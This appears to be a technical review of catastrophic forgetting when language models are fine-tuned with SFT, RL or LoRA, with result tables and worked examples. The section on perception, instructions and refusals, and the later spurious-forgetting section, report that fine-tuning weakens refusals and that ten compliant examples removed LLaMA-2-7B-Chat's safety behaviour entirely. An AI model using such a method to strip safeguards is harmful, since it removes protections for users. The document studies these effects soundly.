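| Subject | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, forgotten | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gained | QwQ-32B, forgotten | QwQ-32B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, written answers | 0.6 | 49.2 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 3.3 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Logic | 4.8 | 28.9 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Science and technology | 6.4 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
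| Common sense | 8.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 9.4 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Language | 10.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Knowledge | 11.7 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Culture | 29.0 | 2.8 | 15.7 | 2.9 |

The results don't show that training to reason erases factual knowledge in general, even though the models seem at first to have become better at reasoning and forgotten facts about the world. The "culture" group contains only two tasks, one about whether sentences about sport are plausible and one about recommending films. The "knowledge" group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. History, law, geography and psychology are in "liberal arts", where neither model lost as much as 10% and both gained slightly more than they lost.

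### Severe losses

Some losses are much larger. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a model with only 250 million weights, on three passes through 392,702 equations such as 24 = 1601c − 1605c. The model's accuracy on new equations rose from 3.1% to 12.0%, but its accuracy on MultiNLI, a language inference test with three possible labels, fell from 81.0% to 16.5%.

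Guessing would give about 33%, so a model that could no longer compare sentences but still answered with the labels should have scored higher than 16.5%. In many cases, it had probably stopped giving any of the three labels. The loss resembles that of early networks, which forgot old sums while learning new ones, and was almost as sudden. MultiNLI accuracy fell below 40% within the first 1,000 of about 4,600 updates. The result comes from one run of a small model, which improved little on the new task. Reynolds also found that mixing some language material into training prevented the loss, as a later section describes.

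Another severe case involves latent reasoning, in which a model does some of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, so that it answers faster and with less computation. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained to reason this way on school mathematics with a method called CoLaR. The paper compared it with the original model and one trained with the paper's own method, which still writes out the steps that need precision.

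| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1 | 37.6 | 61.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.4 | 32.3 | 50.8 |
| Selective method | 42.3 | 38.5 | 61.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The CoLaR model still scored above chance on ARC-Challenge (school science) and well above chance on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), so the team goes too far in concluding from its MMLU score that its general knowledge is gone. The two trained models differ in more than which steps they compress, so comparing them can't establish that selective compression alone caused the difference in their results.

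A model can even get worse at the subject it is trained on. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis by Design*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on six collections of mathematics problems with worked solutions, using 39,000 problems from each. Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to between 23.9% and 40.8%, depending on the collection. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, three collections raised its score and three lowered it.

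The same six collections raised the MATH scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which had started below 5%. Xu and colleagues think Qwen's losses are probably due to forgetting. The results would also fit if the collections taught all three models a similar way of solving problems, which was better than what Mistral and Llama had been doing but worse than what Qwen had been doing.

### Perception, instructions and refusals

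Tests of knowledge and mathematics cover only part of what people use models for. For models that take images as well as text, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with the models they came from. The reasoning versions were generally worse at perception and at handling distorted images. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose RL had also covered skills other than reasoning, stayed close to its earlier level.

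They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, using RL on reasoning problems alone. Its score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on a test of segmentation, which requires marking the part of an image that fits a description, and by about a point on a test of reading text in images. Its scores on the other seven tests rose, including from 50.8 to 62.5 on a test made up of questions that blind people had asked about their photographs. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's references to general abilities suggest, because reasoning training damaged one skill that needs little reasoning and improved most of the others.

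The open models' scores are harder to interpret. Vision-R1-7B scored 47.3 on segmentation but 0 on a test about diagrams, where other models scored between 60 and 80. Random guessing would get some of the questions right, so the grading program probably couldn't parse the model's answers.

Instruction following seems to suffer more than knowledge does. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average, with losses in instruction following and in understanding other languages. In one of its tests, MathIF, the model must solve a mathematics problem under an extra condition, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that ignores the condition fails, even if it has become better at mathematics.

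That average is far higher than most figures in Harmon and colleagues' study, largely because the studies measure different things. On a multiple-choice test, the form of an answer matters little.

Harmon and colleagues also saw this loss in individual answers. When the options in a question were numbers, models trained on programming solutions would give the number instead of the letter the instructions asked for. Others put the answer inside Python code. Models with extra pretraining on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they got only the question, but much of this apparent loss disappeared when the prompt contained a few solved examples. The knowledge is evidently still there, but a user who doesn't supply examples would still get the bad answers.

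The evidence on safety is less direct. On the multiple-choice questions about ethics, truthfulness and safety that Harmon and colleagues include, s1.1-7B forgot 7.5% and gained 9.4%, while OpenMath2-8B forgot 19.5%, more than half of what it had known, and gained 4.0%. These figures don't measure refusals, because a model may pick the safest of four answers in a test and still help with a dangerous request.

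Phan and colleagues cite other studies of behaviour, in which reasoning models made up more facts and users could more easily get them to ignore their safety training (jailbreaking). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024), Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already found that models complied with more harmful requests even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data. Refusing is a learned response, like answering a multiple-choice question with a letter, and training on examples where the right response is always to help may weaken it. Neither MMLU nor a logic test would reveal this change, so refusals need a separate test after fine-tuning on logic.

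### What separates severe losses from mild ones

Forgetting varied most clearly with the training data. In Harmon and colleagues' results, OpenMath2-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B have identical "known before" figures, and both learned by imitating solutions. OpenMath2-8B, trained on mathematics alone, forgot 28.8%, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, forgot 9.3%. More generally, models trained on only one or two subjects forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Part of the difference may come from the form of the answers, since a model trained only on mathematics solutions may treat every question as a mathematics problem.

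The amount of data matters less consistently. All the models trained on small sets of solutions forgot little. With large sets, forgetting ranged from 2.9% for OpenThinker2-32B to 28.8% for OpenMath2-8B, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results. A large training set is therefore not harmful in itself, but narrow material can do more damage when there is more of it.

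Larger models usually forget less. The s1.1 models forgot 7.7% at 7B, 5.3% at 14B and 3.9% at 32B. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, raw forgetting did not fall steadily with size, but the larger models also had more to forget. As a share of prior knowledge, forgetting fell from about 13% at 3B to 9% at 32B. No 32B model in the study forgot more than 8.4%, but none was trained as OpenMath2 was, at large scale on mathematics solutions alone.

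Results from LIMO, another set of worked solutions, also suggest that larger models forget less. Two 32B models trained on versions of it forgot about 3% and gained about 6%. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), 7B to 9B models fine-tuned on LIMO scored lower in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 12.0% in engineering, 5.7% in physics and 5.4% in chemistry, but only 0.3% in history. The losses were largest in subjects that involve a lot of calculation, so the model had probably become worse at working through problems. If it had mainly lost facts, its history score should have fallen more. The two studies used different tests and training settings, so size may not be the only reason the smaller models did worse.

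The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is the easiest condition for a practitioner to change. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain: SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think* (2026) compared several learning rates on Llama-3.1-8B. Higher rates could improve performance on the new task, but they caused substantial drops in earlier abilities. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, training settings that caused larger drops in one ability also tended to cause larger drops in others. A practitioner can therefore learn a good deal from a few well-chosen tests, as long as one of them covers instruction following.

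Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate avoided much of the loss of general ability while the model still learned its new subject about as well. Some reports of severe forgetting may therefore reflect badly chosen settings more than an unavoidable effect of SFT. A comparison between methods is fair only if the researchers have tuned the learning rate for each one.

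Longer training is riskier, but short runs can also cause forgetting. After about 100 rounds of RL, Phan and colleagues' model was worse at perception than before training, and Flan-T5 lost more than half of its MultiNLI accuracy in the first quarter of its training. Because forgetting can happen this early, testing only at the end may be too late to save a good version of the model. Regular tests during training would catch the loss sooner.

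Studies disagree about whether the choice between SFT and RL affects forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two, but their models also differed in starting point, data and length of training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a more controlled comparison by training models on mathematics with each method. The models trained with SFT often lost general abilities, while those trained with RL mostly kept them and improved in other subjects too. They also surveyed open reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little elsewhere.

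The controlled comparison is stronger evidence of the effect of the method itself. But other factors can outweigh the method, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was trained with RL and forgot 21.4%, while the R1-Distill models were trained by imitation and forgot less than 10%. Phan and colleagues' model also lost some of its skill at segmentation after RL on reasoning alone. A model trained with RL on a narrow set of puzzles therefore needs the same tests for forgetting as one trained on written proofs.

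## Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model's old abilities also depend on, and its loss measures only the new task. This is true of both SFT and RL, so it doesn't explain why SFT often causes more forgetting than RL. In 2025 three research groups proposed different explanations, and later studies have found results that don't fully fit any of them.

### How training on one task changes another

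A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show the problem. It takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which it does because both weights are 1. Its new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The loss on each task is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5.

1. On the new task the model outputs 1, which is 2 too low. Since x₂ is 0, the weight w₂ has no effect on this output, so training corrects only w₁, raising it from 1 to 2.
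2. The new output is now 2, which is closer to 3. But the old output has risen from 2 to 3, and the old loss from 0 to 0.5.
3. Further steps bring w₁ close to 3. The model now does the new task correctly, but its old output is 4 and its old loss is 2.

The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, so the model has enough capacity for both. Training doesn't reach these weights because the new task's loss doesn't depend on w₂.

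In a larger model, the effect of one small step on an old task is approximately:

Change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, and each g is a gradient, a list of how fast that task's loss rises as each weight rises. The dot product multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on the new task also helps the old one if the dot product is positive, and harms it if the dot product is negative. Researchers call the negative case gradient interference. After step 1 of the example, g_old is (1, 1) and g_new is (−1, 0), so the dot product is −1 and the formula predicts that the next step will raise the old loss by 0.5. The true rise is 0.625, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss.

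Shenfeld and colleagues compared each weight update in a small image network with the direction that would raise the loss on an old task. The updates that most changed the network's answers on the new task also tended to point more in that direction.

### SFT and RL at equal accuracy

A method that teaches a model less will often make it forget less too, so a fair comparison has to hold accuracy on the new task equal. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, varying settings such as the learning rate. They used GRPO for RL, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and by GPT-4o for chemistry. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six older tests.

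As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on the older tests hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the SFT models' scores on the older tests. The pattern also appeared in a robot-control model, which the team trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

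Larger models also showed the trade-off. The team repeated the SFT experiment on chemistry with 3B, 7B and 14B models. The larger ones started with better general abilities, but all three lost a substantial part of them as they reached high accuracy. Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models, but they did not compare models at equal accuracy on a new task.

### Distance from the base model

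Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. This took far more runs than would have been practical with language models, so they used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing in pictures and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. In the digit task, the network names a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. A picture of a 6 therefore has five correct answers, much as a theorem may have several correct proofs.

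Researchers fine-tuned a network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. One SFT version learned to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another learned to answer 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The RL version was rewarded for answering with any digit of the right parity.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one, KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. When forgetting was plotted against this divergence, the runs fell on a single curve, whatever the method or labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for, for several measures.

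| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to base | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activity, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.71. It is still convenient because researchers can estimate it during training from the new task's prompts, without listing everything the model could do before. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that the safety and helpfulness scores of models fine-tuned on GSM8K fell as the models diverged from the base model, and that larger models had smaller losses.

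A correlation like this doesn't prove that divergence causes forgetting, since longer or more aggressive training could increase both. But two experiments on the small network suggest that the answers a model learns matter more than the algorithm that teaches them. In the first, the team worked out which distribution over correct digits was closest to the base network's answers for each picture, and used it to generate labels for SFT. This "oracle" SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second, they used SFT to train a network on the answers of an RL-trained network, and it matched RL's trade-off.

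### A worked example

Suppose a puzzle has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two fine-tuned models each answer correctly 99% of the time.

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reweighted towards correct answers | 0.825 | 0.165 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Imitating a teacher who always writes B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.20 |

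The reweighted model is an idealised result of RL. Of ten answers from the base model, about five will be A, one B and four C. If training discards the Cs and reinforces the rest, A remains five times as likely as B. The divergences, in nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), are:

Reweighted: 0.5 log(0.5/0.825) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.165) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.01) = −0.250 − 0.050 + 1.476 = 1.18

Imitating: 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.98) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.01) = 1.956 − 0.228 + 1.476 = 3.20

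Dropping the wrong answer adds 1.476 to each model's divergence. The imitating model's divergence is higher because it also dropped A, which was correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of classification. In that model, demonstrations can cause forgetting even when they are all correct, because training fits their style as well as their meaning.

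SFT doesn't have to move a model this far. If the teacher had always written A, the probabilities would have been 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the divergence only 1.37. RL might also reach these probabilities, since it samples A more often than B and so reinforces A more often.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this result. With rewards of 1 and 0, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the base model. They call this principle RL's Razor. They measure closeness by the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π₀), which is 0.46 for the reweighted model and 2.16 for the imitating one. The proof also assumes that the set of possible policies has a simple geometry, which neural networks generally lack. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect RL to stay close to the base model but does not guarantee it.

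### Own answers or wrong answers

RL's advantage might come from training on the model's own answers or from also learning from wrong ones. To find out which matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Model's own current answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

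GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which trained on the model's own answers, preserved more of its earlier abilities than SFT and SimPO, and reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. Adding wrong answers made little difference, since 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The test covered only one task, but it is direct evidence that on-policy data matters more than negative examples.

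Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, on seven tasks in a row. After SFT, its score on ScienceQA, the first task, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%. With GRPO, it fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose slightly after GRPO. The RL models still performed well on earlier tasks when trained without the KL penalty or without the chain of thought, though training without the penalty was unstable.

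Shenfeld and colleagues describe this rival explanation as learning from negative examples. The June 2026 version of the paper instead credits selective updates. Under GRPO, a prompt has no effect when all its answers get the same reward. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer every time, even if the model already answers well or the problem is much too hard for it.

The four-way test is evidence against part of this explanation. Under 1–0 Reinforce, a prompt that the model always gets right still changes the weights, yet the model forgot little. But prompts that it never gets right have no effect under either on-policy method, so skipping them may still limit forgetting. That would fit with RL's Razor, because in both accounts the model avoids learning answers that it would almost never have written itself.

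One of Lai and colleagues' results also fits poorly with their explanation. They removed problems that the model could not solve, expecting more stable training, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. The filter also shrank the training set considerably, which may have affected the result. Their main comparison used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL, and this difference could account for some of SFT's forgetting.

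### Why RL can leave old abilities in place

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less, but explain its effect differently. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or play Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70B Llama model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

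| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in the instruction-tuned Llama models. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler method without GRPO's advantage estimates, generally learned less but also forgot little.

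These results seem to contradict a common intuition. SFT minimises the divergence from the target to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything likely under the target. Researchers call this mode-covering, where a mode is a region of likely answers. RL with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the target, which is called mode-seeking because it penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target but allows it to leave out some of the target's modes. One would therefore expect RL to move probability from the old mode to the new one, and SFT to spread probability over both.

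Chen and colleagues tested the intuition in a simulation where one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the intuition held, and SFT forgot less than RL. By the time each method had gained 0.9 of the overlap with the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge and RL had lost 0.70.

A language model can already do many things, so the team then gave the simulated model two curves, one over the old knowledge and a spare one elsewhere. RL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. SFT shifted probability away from the old curve to cover the new examples, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. RL's advantage shrank when the spare curve started farther from the new task, because RL then began to forget too. This suggests that RL preserves old abilities best when the new task is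 close to something the model can already do.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a related result. Let β be the share of probability that a model gives to its old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap and SFT uses only new data, the loss is:

SFT loss = log[1/(1 − β)] + a term for how well the model fits the new data

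The first term is 1.39 when β is 0.75, 0.29 when β is 0.25, and 0 when β is 0, so training keeps lowering β towards zero even if the model's old behaviour was perfect. In the paper's version of RL, the loss is lowest when β equals the old behaviour's share of the target. But this RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, while the SFT data does not. The theorem therefore can't explain why RL also preserves old abilities without a KL penalty to keep them in the target.

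### Where KL divergence fails to predict forgetting

A model can forget severely even when it learns only from correct answers it wrote before training began, which the reweighting example implies should be safe. Chen and colleagues sampled up to five such answers per prompt and used them for SFT. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points elsewhere and Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0. The likely reason is that repeated training on a few fixed texts teaches the model those texts rather than the wider distribution they came from. The model forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, so the data has to come from the model as it currently is.

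These runs also suggest a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. After training on MMLU, the Qwen 1.5B model that had learned from its own old answers had a divergence of 3.0, while the one that had learned from the larger Llama's answers had a divergence of 9.2. Yet the second forgot slightly less, losing 11.9 points. Across all these models and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The correlation may be weak partly because it combines tasks whose answers differ in length, and the divergence of a whole answer tends to grow with its length.

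Training a model on its own answers may not be enough to prevent forgetting either, if a teacher pulls it towards different answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and learns from a teacher's probabilities for it. The paper proves that a teacher can move the model farther than necessary. Measured by KL(π‖π₀), the excess is the divergence between the teacher and the policy closest to π₀ with the same success rate. In the worked example, the excess for the teacher that always writes B is 2.16 − 0.46 = 1.70.

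Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies underestimated how much RL causes forgetting. Some of the tasks that Lai and colleagues used were years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five visual reasoning tasks released in 2025 and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them one after another. The table shows the model's average accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again after training on all five.

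| Method | Just after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |

RL can cause substantial forgetting, though GRPO caused only about half as much as SFT. On a route-finding task, the GRPO-trained model's accuracy fell to 15.3%, from 20.8% before any training. The KL penalty seems to have helped here, but it did not help consistently across the three model sizes tested.

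They argue that divergence on the new task is the wrong thing to measure. A model could stay close to its earlier answers on geometry problems and still change greatly on medical questions. They prove a limit that uses the old task's prompts instead:

Change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1, H = 200 and D = 0.001, the change can't exceed 0.32, or 32 points on a test with rewards of 0 and 1. The formula guarantees that an old ability is safe if D is small enough, but it doesn't imply that a large D does harm.

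In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that the RL model retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, despite diverging further from the base model. They then examined the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, that the base model had used to answer questions. The RL model still used about 68% of them and the SFT model about 52%. The team suggests that forgetting depends on whether training preserves such internal circuits. But they measured divergence on the old tasks, so the result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, which uses divergence on the new task. They also studied only one model and began RL from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

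### How RL forgets its own lessons

A model can also forget what it learned earlier in the same RL run, even if the training problems never change. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how RL selects its own data. Once a model always solves a puzzle, training concentrates on others and may make the model forget how to solve the first.

To isolate the effect, the team saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the base model. They trained one copy on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The table shows three of the six comparisons. "Lost" is the gap between a model's best accuracy on a problem during training and its final accuracy on that problem, averaged across problems.

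| Model and task | Order | Final accuracy | Lost | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Knights and Knaves | Original | 51.0 | 9.5 | 79.6 |
| | Shuffled | 47.9 | 7.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Original | 23.2 | 7.9 | 51.9 |
| | Shuffled | 26.0 | 3.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | Original | 53.2 | 12.4 | 71.2 |
| | Shuffled | 57.0 | 4.3 | 77.6 |

The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons, although it sometimes helped the model learn more. On Knights and Knaves, it led to higher final accuracy despite the extra forgetting. Since both copies received the same answers, the difference must come from the order. This may help explain the earlier finding that a model can lose the ability to solve some problems during RL even as its average score rises. It also means that on-policy data, which protects abilities from before training, can put abilities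 learned during training at risk.

### Erased or only unused

A fine-tuned language model may still have abilities that it no longer shows, like the early networks that quickly relearned what they seemed to have lost. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that this happens because the model misidentifies which of its many tasks a prompt calls for, and that a carefully chosen prompt can bring the old ability back.

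Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested the idea in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) by trying to restore lost abilities with a little training. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every request. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that it resisted, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals, and the score returned to about 99%. Ten refusals could hardly have taught the model everything it knew about harmful requests, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

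A second experiment used invented people, so that the team could control exactly what the model knew.

1. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and universities.
2. They taught it to answer questions about these people, which it did almost perfectly.
3. They trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the first group fell to about 10%.
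4. They took copies of the model from different points in this training, gave each one a single pass through the questions about half of the first group, and tested it on the other half.

The copies from the first 150 updates recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training recovered to 96%. The recovery training contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must still have contained the facts about them. By this measure, about four points of the loss were real, and the team calls the rest spurious forgetting.

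They also found gradient interference at the start of the new training, when the weight changes that improved one task opposed those that improved the other. The first 150 updates changed the weights in nearly the same directions as step 2 had, which suggests that these updates mostly undid the model's way of answering the old questions and left the facts intact. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that this kind of damage mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would help explain why a few updates can cause or repair it.

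The experiment with invented people tested recall of facts, and a skill such as multi-step deduction might not survive as well. But Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a series of eight tasks, including mathematics and programming. Accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during later training. In Harmon and colleagues' study, lost scores recovered when the prompt contained a few solved examples, which is further evidence that some abilities go unused rather than disappear.

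Other evidence suggests that SFT can change a model's internal representations as well as the way it answers. Shenfeld and colleagues gave their models random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. A changed representation might still support the old abilities, so this doesn't show that the SFT model had lost them.

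If a model stops using an ability during RL, the loss can still be lasting. Shen and colleagues point out that if a model stops producing any correct answers to a kind of problem, more RL on those problems can't restore the ability, even if the model still has the underlying knowledge, as it did in the SFT experiments.

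## How LoRA changes the trade-off

LoRA was designed to save memory by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones, but limiting how a model can change may also limit what it forgets. LoRA often reduces forgetting, though partly because the model also learns less, and with some settings the model forgets more than it would with full fine-tuning.

### How LoRA works

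A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers. LoRA replaces a chosen matrix with:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

LoRA freezes the original matrix, W₀, and trains only B and A, which together are called an adapter. If W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, so BA has the same shape as W₀. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until training changes B.

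Suppose r and α are both 1, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 1). Then BA has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). One row of a rank-1 update is always a multiple of the other, whatever values B and A take in training. The adapter's output also depends only on the input's component in the direction of A. For the input (1, 0), the adapter adds (3, 6) to the output. For the input (1, −3), Ax is 3 − 3 = 0, so the adapter adds nothing and the output is the same as before fine-tuning.

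A rank-r adapter responds to at most r directions in its input. Old abilities that depend on other directions are safe, but the new task's loss does not penalize the adapter for using directions that old abilities depend on.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, 0.78% as many as the full matrix holds. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many.

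Changing fewer weights saves memory, because training stores a gradient and some running averages for every weight it changes. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs slightly more than running it. LoRA also takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because it skips the gradient for W₀. QLoRA, a popular variant, saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits.

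The original version of LoRA, published in 2021, attached adapters to just two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes a later practice of adapting every layer's matrices, including the MLP (feed-forward) matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights.

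### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman's team trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They also tried instruction tuning on questions with answers, using about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tested LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

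HumanEval measures learning in code, and GSM8K measures it in mathematics. Retention is the average score on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The table shows percentages for LoRA at rank 256, except for one retention score at rank 64.

| Training | Learning, LoRA | Learning, full | Retention, LoRA | Retention, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
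| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 (rank 64) | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

The learning scores are the best that each method reached. Some retention scores come from later in training, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model. In mathematics instruction tuning, for example, the retention scores were measured after 16 passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached its best GSM8K score after four.

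LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly more after training on mathematics. In continued pretraining it also learned less, even at rank 256. The 9.5-point gap in code instruction tuning may overstate LoRA's advantage, because the rank-64 model had learned less code. Its HumanEval score after four passes through the data was 41.7%, about eight points below the best score for full fine-tuning. But Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA at rank 256 learned code about as well as full fine-tuning in this setting and still forgot less. In mathematics instruction tuning, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off.

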